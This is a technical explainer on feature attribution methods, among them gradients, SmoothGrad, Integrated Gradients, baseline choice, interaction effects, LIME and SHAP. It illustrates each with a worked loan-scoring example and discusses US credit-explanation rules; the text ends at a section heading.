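# Explaining the predictions of complex models: gradients and second derivatives compared with LIME and SHAP

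## What is a post-hoc explanation?

A post-hoc explanation explains a machine-learning model's prediction after training, without changing the model. Such explanations are needed mostly because models are so large. A neural network may pass an input through millions of multiplications before it returns a number, and nobody can work out the reason for that number by reading the weights. Two families of methods are widely used. Gradient methods take derivatives of the model's output and treat them as measures of influence. Perturbation-based methods change the input many times, record the output each time and summarise the results. The best known are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

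The alternative is to train a model that people can understand directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression with few terms. Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, calls this interpretability by design. He concedes that the boundary is not sharp, because even with a logistic regression, people must do some arithmetic on the coefficients to express an effect as a change in probability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary training optimises only prediction, so a method applied afterwards may succeed in explaining the model but is not guaranteed to.

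### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant a risk score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. Two numbers go in: x1 measures debt relative to income and x2 measures missed payments, each on a scale where 0 is a clean record and 1 is a bad one. An applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 scores 9, and the lender says no. The applicant's "why?" could mean several things:

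- *Which features mattered?* The debts, the missed payments or both, and by how much.
- *Which features acted together?* Perhaps heavy debt alone would have passed, and missed payments alone would have passed, and only the combination sank the application.
- *Which training examples shaped the answer?* The model learned its scoring from past borrowers. If a clerk wrongly recorded a batch of old loans as defaults, those records may have pushed the score up, and no amount of study of the applicant's own file would bring that to light.

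Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish feature attribution, which scores input features; data attribution, which scores training examples; and component attribution, which scores the neurons and layers inside a network. They argue that these fields share most of their techniques and differ mainly in what they score. That seems right about the mathematics, but it makes the answers easy to confuse. For example, a lender who learns that debt counted heavily in a prediction still doesn't know which old loans in the training data led the model to weight debt that way.

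### Attributions and baselines

A model, for present purposes, is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x1, ..., xd) and returns a number, the prediction f(x). For a classifier the number is the score of one class. The lender's model is small enough to write out:

f(x1, x2) = 3x1 + 2x2 + 4x1x2

At (1, 1) this gives 3 + 2 + 4 = 9.

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature, that gives the feature's share of a single prediction or its effect on it. Measuring a share requires something to compare the prediction with, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the reference or baseline. The usual choices they list are a vector of zeros, the population average, a sample of real cases from the training data, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image. Most methods in their survey aim at completeness,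 which means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. If the baseline is the clean record (0, 0), where f = 0, complete attributions must add up to exactly 9 points.

The choice of baseline can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey show this with the bare product x1x2 at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half of the prediction of 1, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it because the first has the same value at both points. The same happens with the lender's function when the applicant is compared with someone who has equally heavy debts but no missed payments, at (1, 0). The gap is 9 − 3 = 6 points, all attributed to the missed payments. Both baselines are valid, so an attribution is hard to interpret unless its baseline is stated.

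American lenders face this choice because the law entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes two acceptable ways to choose them in its *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who scored at or just above the pass mark or of all applicants. These two baselines can produce different reasons. The lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the application, and the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help anyone. The letter to the applicant is therefore what *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls a rationale, a set of important features with no values attached. People often compute attributions and keep the largest few as the rationale.

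These explanations are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes a model's average behaviour over many cases, and it can miss what decided a particular case. If 5 applicants in 100 have both heavy debts and missed payments, the term 4x1x2 adds only 0.2 points to the average score, even though it added 4 points to the score of the applicant whom the lender refused.

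An attribution also describes the model, not the world. Lowering x1 in the formula lowers the score, but whether paying off a credit card would make this person more likely to repay a loan is a causal question. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods help answer causal questions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold.

### When features act together

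The score is 3 when the debts are set to 1 and the missed payments to 0, and 2 when these values are swapped. Someone who knew only these separate effects would expect an applicant with both problems to score 5 and get the loan, because 5 is below the cut-off of 6. The real score is 9. The 4-point difference is the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects.

In the general definition, two features x1 and x2 interact if the function cannot be written as the sum of two parts, one that leaves out x1 and one that leaves out x2. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, extend this to larger groups, which interact if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member. Their example is the phrase "not good" in a film review, where the sentiment depends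 on the two words together.

For two features there is a simple check, which *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) illustrates with the corners of a rectangle. Take the value with both features changed, subtract the two values with one feature changed, and add back the baseline:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 9 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 4

A nonzero result proves that the features interact, but a result of zero rules out an interaction only at those four points. Features can also interact without being multiplied together, as in the function ReLU(x1 + x2), which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. With corners at 0 and 1, the check gives 0, as if the features were additive. With corners at −1 and 1, it gives 2, which proves that they interact.

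### Derivatives with respect to inputs and to parameters

The first derivative ∂f/∂x1 is the rate at which the output changes when x1 changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. For the lender's function it is 3 + 4x2. Each extra unit of debt therefore raises the output by 3 points for an applicant with no missed payments, and by 7 points for one with x2 = 1. The gradient is the list of first derivatives, one per feature.

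The slope for debt thus depends on the missed payments. The mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 measures this dependence as the rate at which the slope for x1 changes as x2 changes, and here it equals 4 everywhere. The input Hessian is the table of second derivatives for all pairs of features. For this function, both off-diagonal entries are 4, and the diagonal entries are 0 because the slope for each feature doesn't change with that feature's own value.

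The mixed derivative and the corner check both give 4 because, for a smooth function, adding up the mixed derivative over the whole rectangle gives exactly the corner result. This leads to a second definition of interaction, in which two features interact if the squared mixed derivative, averaged over inputs, is above zero. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) credits this definition to Friedman and Popescu. Tsang and colleagues point out that it fails for the many neural networks made of ReLU units, whose graphs are straight lines joined at a bend. The second derivatives of these networks are zero wherever they exist, even when the features plainly interact.

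One can also hold the applicant's features fixed and vary the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. In this model, f = w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x1x2, with w1 = 3, w2 = 2 and w3 = 4. Researchers usually take parameter derivatives of the training loss L, which measures how badly the predictions miss the known outcomes. If the training data contain a single past borrower at (1, 1) with a recorded outcome of 10, the model predicts 9 and the squared-error loss is (9 − 10)² = 1. Then ∂L/∂w3 = 2 × (9 − 10) × 1 = −2, so a slightly larger w3 would fit this borrower better.

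The second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of parameters form the parameter Hessian. In this example, its entry for w1 and w3 is 2, which is unrelated to the 4 in the input Hessian. The literature calls both tables "the Hessian", and Zhang and colleagues list methods based on either one as second-order techniques. The input Hessian helps show which features acted together. Influence functions use the parameter Hessian to estimate how a model would change if one training example were given less weight or removed, which helps show which examples mattered.

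### What each family needs

Gradient methods, such as plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, require a model with useful derivatives and access to its internal steps, because the computer calculates the derivatives by working backwards through those steps from the output to the input. A decision tree doesn't have useful derivatives, even when it is published in full, because its output changes in jumps and the slope is zero between them.

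LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, need only a model's outputs. The user submits altered inputs and collects the predictions, without needing to see the model's weights. Molnar calls such methods model-agnostic, and calls those that rely on a model's internals model-specific. Methods in the same family can differ in this respect. TreeSHAP, another version of SHAP, is fast because it uses the structure of the trees.

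Who can check a model with a given method depends on the access that method needs. An outside auditor with permission to query a lender's model can run KernelSHAP on it, given some reference data to serve as the baseline, but can't run Integrated Gradients without the lender's cooperation. Influence functions require even more access, to the parameters, the loss and the training records, which banks seldom share with outsiders.

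### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. The CFPB sets a similar standard by requiring that lenders' stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In a footnote to its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the agency warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and said that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the accuracy requirement remains in its official comment.

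Faithfulness is easier to define than to measure, because different tests can favor different explanations. Consider two attributions for the refused applicant: (5, 4), which splits the interaction equally between the features, and (7, 6), which counts it in full for both. Resetting one feature at a time to its baseline lowers the score by 7 for debt and by 6 for missed payments, so (7, 6) is exactly right and (5, 4) is 2 too low each time. Resetting both together lowers the score by 9, which is the sum of (5, 4), whereas (7, 6) sums to 13 and overshoots by 4. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* finds that published tests can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

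Stability, which is separate from faithfulness, is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method or alters the input slightly. A method that attributed every refusal to income would be perfectly stable but useless. If a model's slope changes sharply between two nearly identical applicants, a faithful report of the slope must change too. However, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proposes measures of faithfulness and stability and shows, in theory and in experiments, that the right amount of smoothing can improve both.

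Retraining changes the model, so it can also change the explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Their example is a credit model that uses both annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings on the same data, with only the random seed changed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. A lender that retrains every quarter could therefore send two identical applicants different reasons, even though SHAP computed its values correctly for each model.

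## What does a gradient say about a prediction?

The gradient is the list of a prediction's slopes. For the refused applicant, the slope is 3 + 4x₂ = 7 for debt and 2 + 4x₁ = 6 for missed payments, so the gradient is (7, 6). A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to explain image classifiers. In a linear model, they reasoned, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image x a linear function approximates it:

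f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σi δi × ∂f/∂xi

The slopes take the place of the weights. Simonyan and colleagues drew them as a saliency map, in which steeper slopes, up or down, make brighter pixels. They used the maps to locate objects in photographs for a 2013 competition. With five guesses allowed, they failed on 46.4% of the test photographs, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The result is respectable because their network had learned only from the names of the objects, not their positions.

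But slopes depend on units. If the lender measured debt from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the slope would drop from 7 to 0.07, though every applicant would get the same score. A slope is also a rate, whereas the applicant wants to know how many of the 9 points came from the debts.

### Gradient times input

A simple remedy is to multiply each slope by the feature's value:

gradient × input for feature i = xi × ∂f/∂xi

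The units now cancel, since 100 × 0.07 is 7 again. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the feature adds to the prediction. In other models, it helps estimate how much the prediction would change if the whole input dropped to zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) noted in *Not Just A Black Box*.

For the applicant, the products are 7 and 6, which add up to 13 instead of 9 because both slopes count the joint term 4x₁x₂ in full.

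Gradient times input also gives any feature with the value zero an attribution of zero, whatever its effect. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If the image format codes black as 0, gradient times input can never highlight the ball. They add that multiplying by the input can copy edges from the photograph onto the map, so a map's sharpness may come from the photograph.

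### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps made from raw gradients look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle appears because the gradient fluctuates with changes to the image too small to matter, though they allowed that the network might depend on those scattered pixels. To check, they changed an image gradually, by an amount too small for a person to see, and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The gradient changed a great deal, even though the network classified every version correctly.

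SmoothGrad therefore averages the slopes over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGradi(x) = (1/n) Σk ∂f/∂xi (x + εk)

Each εk is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. On 200 randomly chosen images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

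How good an explanation looks is weak evidence that it is correct, though. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a network that recognised handwritten digits largely by the brightness of a corner patch, which had been added to each image to encode the answer. A gradient method correctly highlighted the patch, but a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, traced the digit neatly and so looked like the better explanation.

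Smoothing also changes which model the explanation describes. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed slopes is exactly the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is an average of the original model's outputs nearby. This does not hold for versions of SmoothGrad that average absolute slopes. For example, if the slopes alternate between +5 and −5, the signed average is 0 but the absolute average is 5. Noise can also push pixels in some copies of the image outside their valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains after smoothing to these copies.

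SmoothGrad again gives (7, 6) for the lender's function. The slopes, 3 + 4x2 and 2 + 4x1, are linear, so the noise averages out and the interaction between x1 and x2 is still counted twice.

### Saturation

Suppose another lender's score rises with missed payments until x = 1 and then stays level:

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

An applicant with x = 2 scores 1 and one with a clean record scores 0, so the missed payments account for the entire score. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both attribute none of the score to the missed payments. SmoothGrad helps only if the noise is wide enough to move some copies below x = 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to show saturation, in which a feature has had its effect and further change makes no difference. Image classifiers saturate too. When *Visualizing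 the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gradually brightened a photograph from black, the score for the correct class rose early and then barely changed.

Resetting one feature at a time can fail for the same reason. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output is x1 + x2, capped at 1. When both features are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough by itself, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0.

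### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid saturation by measuring the slopes all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature has moved.

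For the refused applicant and a baseline of (0, 0), the line passes through the points (α, α). Along it, the slope for debt is 3 + 4α, which averages 5, and the slope for missed payments is 2 + 4α, which averages 4. Each feature changes by 1, so the attributions are 5 and 4, which add up to 9. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so it averages ½. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in missed payments gives that feature the full point.

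The attributions always add up to the whole change in the prediction because of the chain rule. Over each small step along the line, the prediction changes by each feature's slope times that feature's movement, summed over all features. Integrated Gradients credits each feature with its own terms from every step.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, ending at the input. With m = 1 and a zero baseline, this is gradient times input. The total for the applicant is 13 with one point, 11 with two and 9.2 with twenty. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the total with the actual difference in predictions and add points if they differ too much.

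### The axioms and what they rule out

Sundararajan and colleagues first tried to justify their method by experiment, but found no test that could distinguish a bad explanation from a flawed model or from the effects of unnatural test inputs. They used axioms instead, properties that any acceptable attribution should have.

Gradient times input doesn't satisfy completeness, because its attributions for the applicant don't add up to 9. Completeness also lets us calculate how much a group of features contributed to a prediction. In one molecule that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs together contributed −3%.

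Sensitivity has two parts. The first requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this requirement because it is zero in the saturated example. Completeness guarantees the first part, because the attribution of the only feature that differs must equal the whole change in the prediction. The second part requires an attribution of zero for any feature the function does not depend on, which rules out spreading credit evenly over all the features.

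Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that return the same output for every input. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, fails this requirement because its attributions can depend on how the network is built. It compares each neuron's activation on the input with its activation on a baseline, divides the difference among the neuron's own inputs and passes the shares back to the features. This takes only one backward pass, satisfies completeness and handles saturation.

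Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks that compute the same function:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), both networks return 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because it uses only the slopes of the overall function, which is the same for both networks. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and SHAP also give the same attributions for networks that compute the same function.

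But other methods satisfy these axioms too. Suppose the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the debts first and the missed payments second. The score goes from 0 to 3 and then to 9, so the attributions are (3, 6). In the opposite order they are (7, 2). Both results satisfy every axiom above, but the larger attribution goes to the missed payments in the first and to the debts in the second.

Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line by adding a symmetry requirement. Two features must receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The straight line is the only single path that always meets this requirement, but methods that average over several paths can meet it too. Sarpong and Commey conclude that Integrated Gradients still rests on assumptions, because each proof of its uniqueness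 restricts which methods it considers. That seems right. The axioms exclude some poor methods, but they can't show that 5 and 4 are the only correct shares.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a typical approved borrower at (0.5, 0), who has moderate debts and no missed payments. That borrower scores 1.5, which leaves 7.5 points to explain. Integrated Gradients now attributes 2.5 points to the debts and 5 to the missed payments. The missed payments are therefore the main reason for the refusal in this comparison, whereas debt was the main reason in the comparison with the clean record.

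Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself. They also recommend that it carry no signal of its own. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", but its own features would distort the attributions if it were used as a baseline. They suggest a black image for image classifiers and a vector of zeros for text models.

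Zero does not always mean absence, though. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar of 0 would get an attribution of 0 because it equals the baseline, even though that level would be fatal. For the same reason, black pixels get no attribution when the baseline is a black image.

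The article compares several alternatives for images, all with drawbacks, and does not choose an overall best. A blurred copy gives little weight to areas that were smooth to begin with, and random noise can match some pixels by chance. In tests that removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 images, baselines of training images and uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a test can favour a baseline similar to its method of removing pixels.

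The choice of baseline still affects results in recent work. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs. The score (higher is better) was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an average can be a poor baseline elsewhere, because the average state of a complicated system may never occur.

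Another option is to use many baselines. Expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, averages Integrated Gradients over baselines from the training data:

EGi(x) = average over x′ and α of (xi − x′i) × ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))

Each sample needs only one random baseline and one random point on the line. If the training data held just the two borrowers at (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), the applicant's attributions would be the average of (5, 4) and (2.5, 5), which is (3.75, 4.5). These add up to 8.25, the applicant's score minus the average score of the two borrowers. GradientSHAP works in much the same way but also adds noise to the input, as Cedro and Chlebus (2026) describe in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*.

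Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic data. One test kept the features with the largest positive attributions, replaced the rest with averages and measured how high the output stayed. Expected gradients scored 3.73, Integrated Gradients 3.67, plain gradients 0.10 and a random ranking 0.03. Most of the gain over plain gradients came from using a baseline, and averaging over many baselines added little. Anyone using expected gradients must still choose which people or images to include as baselines.

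Shrikumar and colleagues give the most practical advice, which is to ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a DNA sequence, they used shuffled copies of it. For a refused loan, a sensible answer is the applicants who were only just approved, which is also one of the comparisons the American regulator accepts.

### The hidden interaction

No choice of baseline gets around the fact that these methods return one number per feature. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) works out what Integrated Gradients does with interactions. For a function with no terms above second order, it gives feature i

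∂f/∂xi × Δi + ½ ∂²f/∂xi² × Δi² + ½ Σj≠i ∂²f/∂xi∂xj × ΔiΔj

where Δi is the feature's distance from the baseline and the derivatives are those at the baseline. The last term hands each feature half of every interaction it takes part in. For the applicant, the debts get 3 + ½ × 4 = 5 and the missed payments get 2 + ½ × 4 = 4.

A second lender with the additive score 5x1 + 4x2 would give the applicant the same 9 points and the same attributions, 5 and 4. But if the applicant halved the debts, the first lender's score would fall to 5.5, below the cut-off of 6, while the second lender's would fall only to 6.5. Only the first lender would then grant the loan, and the identical attributions don't show this difference.

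Interactions between features can make the attributions vanish. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions at (0, 0), where nothing has changed from the baseline, and at (1, 1), where two strong effects have cancelled out. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions. Janizek and colleagues used second derivatives to tell the two cases apart, in a method they called Integrated Hessians.

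## How do LIME and SHAP explain a prediction?

LIME and SHAP switch parts of the input off, record how the model's output changes and reduce the results to one number per part. Neither method uses derivatives. For the refused applicant, "on" means the applicant's own value of 1 and "off" means the baseline value of 0. The lender's score is 0 with both features off, 3 with only the debts on, 2 with only the missed payments on and 9 with both on.

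### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME for models that are too complicated to describe as a whole but may behave simply around any one input. It fits a linear model to that neighbourhood in five steps:

1. Divide the input into components that a person would recognise and that can be on or off. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels, known as superpixels.
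2. Make many copies of the input with random components switched off, by deleting the words or greying out the patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ is the kernel width, and a small σ makes LIME ignore all but the closest copies.
5. Fit a linear model g to the outputs by making the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible, using at most K components.

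The slopes of g are the explanation. Their number is limited to K because nobody can take in hundreds of slopes. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the K components with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak slopes to zero, and then refitted their slopes by least squares.

Suppose LIME gives equal weight to the lender's four on/off combinations. The best linear fit is then

g = −1 + 5z1 + 4z2

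where z1 and z2 are 1 when the debts and the missed payments are on and 0 when they are off. The slope for debt is the average score with the debts on, (3 + 9)/2 = 6, minus the average with them off, (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The fit gives the applicant a score of 8 instead of 9 and a clean record −1 instead of 0. LIME therefore doesn't satisfy completeness, since the slopes are the best compromise over all the copies and nothing forces them to add up to the prediction.

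Now let closeness count. If the weights are 1 with both features on, 0.5 with one on and 0.25 with none on, which is what a kernel width of about 1.2 gives, the slopes rise to about 5.67 and 4.67. More generally, if each feature that is switched off multiplies the weight by w, the slopes are

3 + 4/(1 + w) for debt and 2 + 4/(1 + w) for missed payments.

At w = 1, each feature gets half of the 4-point interaction. As w approaches 0, each gets all of it, and the slopes approach the gradient's values, 7 and 6. The kernel width determines how much of the interaction LIME counts twice, and few people who set the width will know this.

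The agreement with the gradient depends on the lender's function being linear in each feature separately. LIME switches a feature off completely, so it measures the total change in the score rather than the slope at one point. In the saturated example, where the score stops rising after x = 1, the gradient at x = 2 is 0. LIME would compare the scores at 2 and 0 and correctly report a difference of 1.

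### The choices a LIME user makes

A bad kernel width can make LIME omit a feature that the model uses. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) applies a simplified version of LIME to a linear model, and changing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed such a feature from the explanation. LIME's documentation gives a default width of 0.75√d for tables, where d is the number of columns, and 0.25 for images, but these defaults don't adapt to the model being explained.

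The same width can also be far too narrow or rather wide, depending on the distance measure. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculate in *GLIME* that a width of 0.25 leaves almost every copy of a photograph with a negligible weight. With 20 patches, hiding one cuts the weight to about 10⁻⁷, and hiding ten cuts it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. LIME's software adds a small penalty on large slopes, and when the data have so little weight, this penalty dominates and pulls the explanation towards zero. But the *GLIME* calculation takes the squared distance to be the number of hidden patches, whereas LIME's documented default for images is cosine distance, which is never more than 1 here. With cosine distance, the original formula gives a copy with ten of its 20 patches hidden a weight of about 0.25.

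LIME can rarely try every combination of components, so the number of copies matters. Twenty components allow more than a million combinations, but by default the software draws 1,000 copies for an image and 5,000 for a row of a table. With too few copies, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the slopes approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, although narrow kernels can require far more copies.

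A numerical feature such as income has no natural "off" position, so by default LIME's software cuts each column into quartiles, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a random quartile for each feature and draws a value from it. A component is on if the copy's value falls in the same quartile as the original's. The explanation then concerns a range, such as "debt above 0.75". Garreau and von Luxburg consider this a large part of LIME's appeal.

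It also changes the comparison. With a very wide kernel, each slope is the average prediction for copies inside the applicant's quartile minus the average for copies outside it. If past applicants were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on both features, LIME would report about 2.5 for debt and 2 for missed payments. These are half of the earlier 5 and 4 because LIME compares the applicant with everyone outside the top quarter rather than with a clean record. Someone at (0.8, 0.8) scores only 6.56 but would get the same explanation as the applicant who scores 9, since both are in the top quarter on both features. But a small change that takes a person across a quartile boundary can change the explanation completely.

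Users can turn the quartiles off. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, had to do so in an experiment on giving a model binned ages, because LIME would otherwise have binned the ages itself. Without quartiles, a coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of the feature, so its units differ from those of the quartile version and of SHAP. In this mode, the software also centres its copies by default on the average of the training data, not on the person whose prediction it is explaining, so only the weights make the explanation local.

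Garreau and von Luxburg find that when the model is linear, default LIME without feature selection gives slopes proportional to the model's coefficients, and slopes of zero, apart from sampling noise, for features the model ignores. But for decision trees and other models that divide the data into boxes, they find artefacts that could mislead a user.

LIME's software reports R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear fit accounts for. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users such a measure because a model may be far from linear even close to the input. A low R² is a useful warning, but a high one can mislead. The equally weighted fit to the lender's function has an R² of 0.91, although it misses the interaction that caused the refusal. A good fit also does not help if the components are wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia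 photographs "retro". No list of patches can explain that label, because the colour is everywhere in the image.

### Shapley values

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a sum that several players earn together. What each player adds depends on who has already joined the group, so in 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed paying each player the average of what they add over every order in which the group could form. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the prediction minus the baseline prediction as the sum.

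The refused applicant's features can join in two orders. If the debts come first, they add 3 and the missed payments then add 6. If the missed payments come first, they add 2 and the debts then add 7. On average, the debts add (3 + 7)/2 = 5 and the missed payments add (6 + 2)/2 = 4.

The number of orders grows very fast, reaching 3.6 million for ten features. But what a feature adds depends only on which features came before it, not on the order in which they came, so the formula groups the orders by that set S:

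φi = ΣS |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The value function v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. With two features, the fraction is ½ for both possible sets.

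Lundberg and Lee justify this formula with three properties. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero attribution. Consistency means that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties, so LIME, which sets its weights by rule of thumb, must sometimes violate local accuracy or consistency.

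That is a strong argument for using Shapley values to divide up a total, but not for using them to find how far the score would fall without the debts. The proof also takes the value function v(S) as given, so two people can correctly compute Shapley values for the same prediction and get different results if they define v(S) differently.

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's judgement. They described a sickness score of 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither, and asked 30 people to divide the 2 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was 1 point each, which matches the Shapley values. This suggests that the division seems natural to people who already understand the function, but it is little evidence of whether the same numbers would help someone who has never seen the function, such as a refused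 applicant.

### KernelSHAP as a weighted regression

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with LIME's own procedure, a weighted linear fit to on/off copies. Lundberg and Lee removed the penalty on complexity and replaced the closeness weights with

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where k is the number of features that are on and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite for the copy with everything off and the copy with everything on, which forces the fit to be exact at both. The remaining weights don't measure closeness to the input. With ten features, a copy with one feature on gets the same weight as a copy with nine on, and both get 70 times the weight of a copy with five on. These lopsided copies show what a feature adds when it joins first or last.

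For the lender's function, the two infinite weights fix the intercept at 0 and make the slopes add up to 9. Among slopes that do so, 5 and 4 come closest to the scores of 3 and 2 for one feature alone. The fitted scores show how this differs from LIME:

| Features on | Model's score | LIME, equal weights | LIME, weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 | −1.78 | 0 |
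| Debts only | 3 | 4 | 3.89 | 5 |
| Missed payments only | 2 | 3 | 2.89 | 4 |
| Both | 9 | 8 | 8.56 | 9 |

No straight-line formula can fit all four scores exactly, so both methods have errors, but in different places. KernelSHAP matches the prediction and the baseline exactly but is 2 points too high for each feature alone. Equally weighted LIME is off by 1 point on all four scores.

LIME with equal weights and KernelSHAP give the same slopes here only because there are two features. For the product x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1), with zeros as the baseline, each Shapley value is 1/3, but each slope from equally weighted LIME is 1/4, so the LIME slopes add up to only three quarters of the prediction.

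In practice, KernelSHAP samples sets of features. For each set, it keeps the applicant's values for the features that are present, fills in the others from a background dataset and averages the predictions. Patel explained a random forest that predicted incomes from 12 features, using 1,500 sampled sets and 40 background rows. Each explanation required about 60,000 altered inputs. Patel also turned off the software's default feature selection, which can return exact zeros and prevent the values from adding up to the prediction.

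The background rows are the baseline. If they are the borrowers at (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), the refused applicant's Shapley values are 3.75 and 4.5, the same as the applicant's expected gradients with that baseline.

### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

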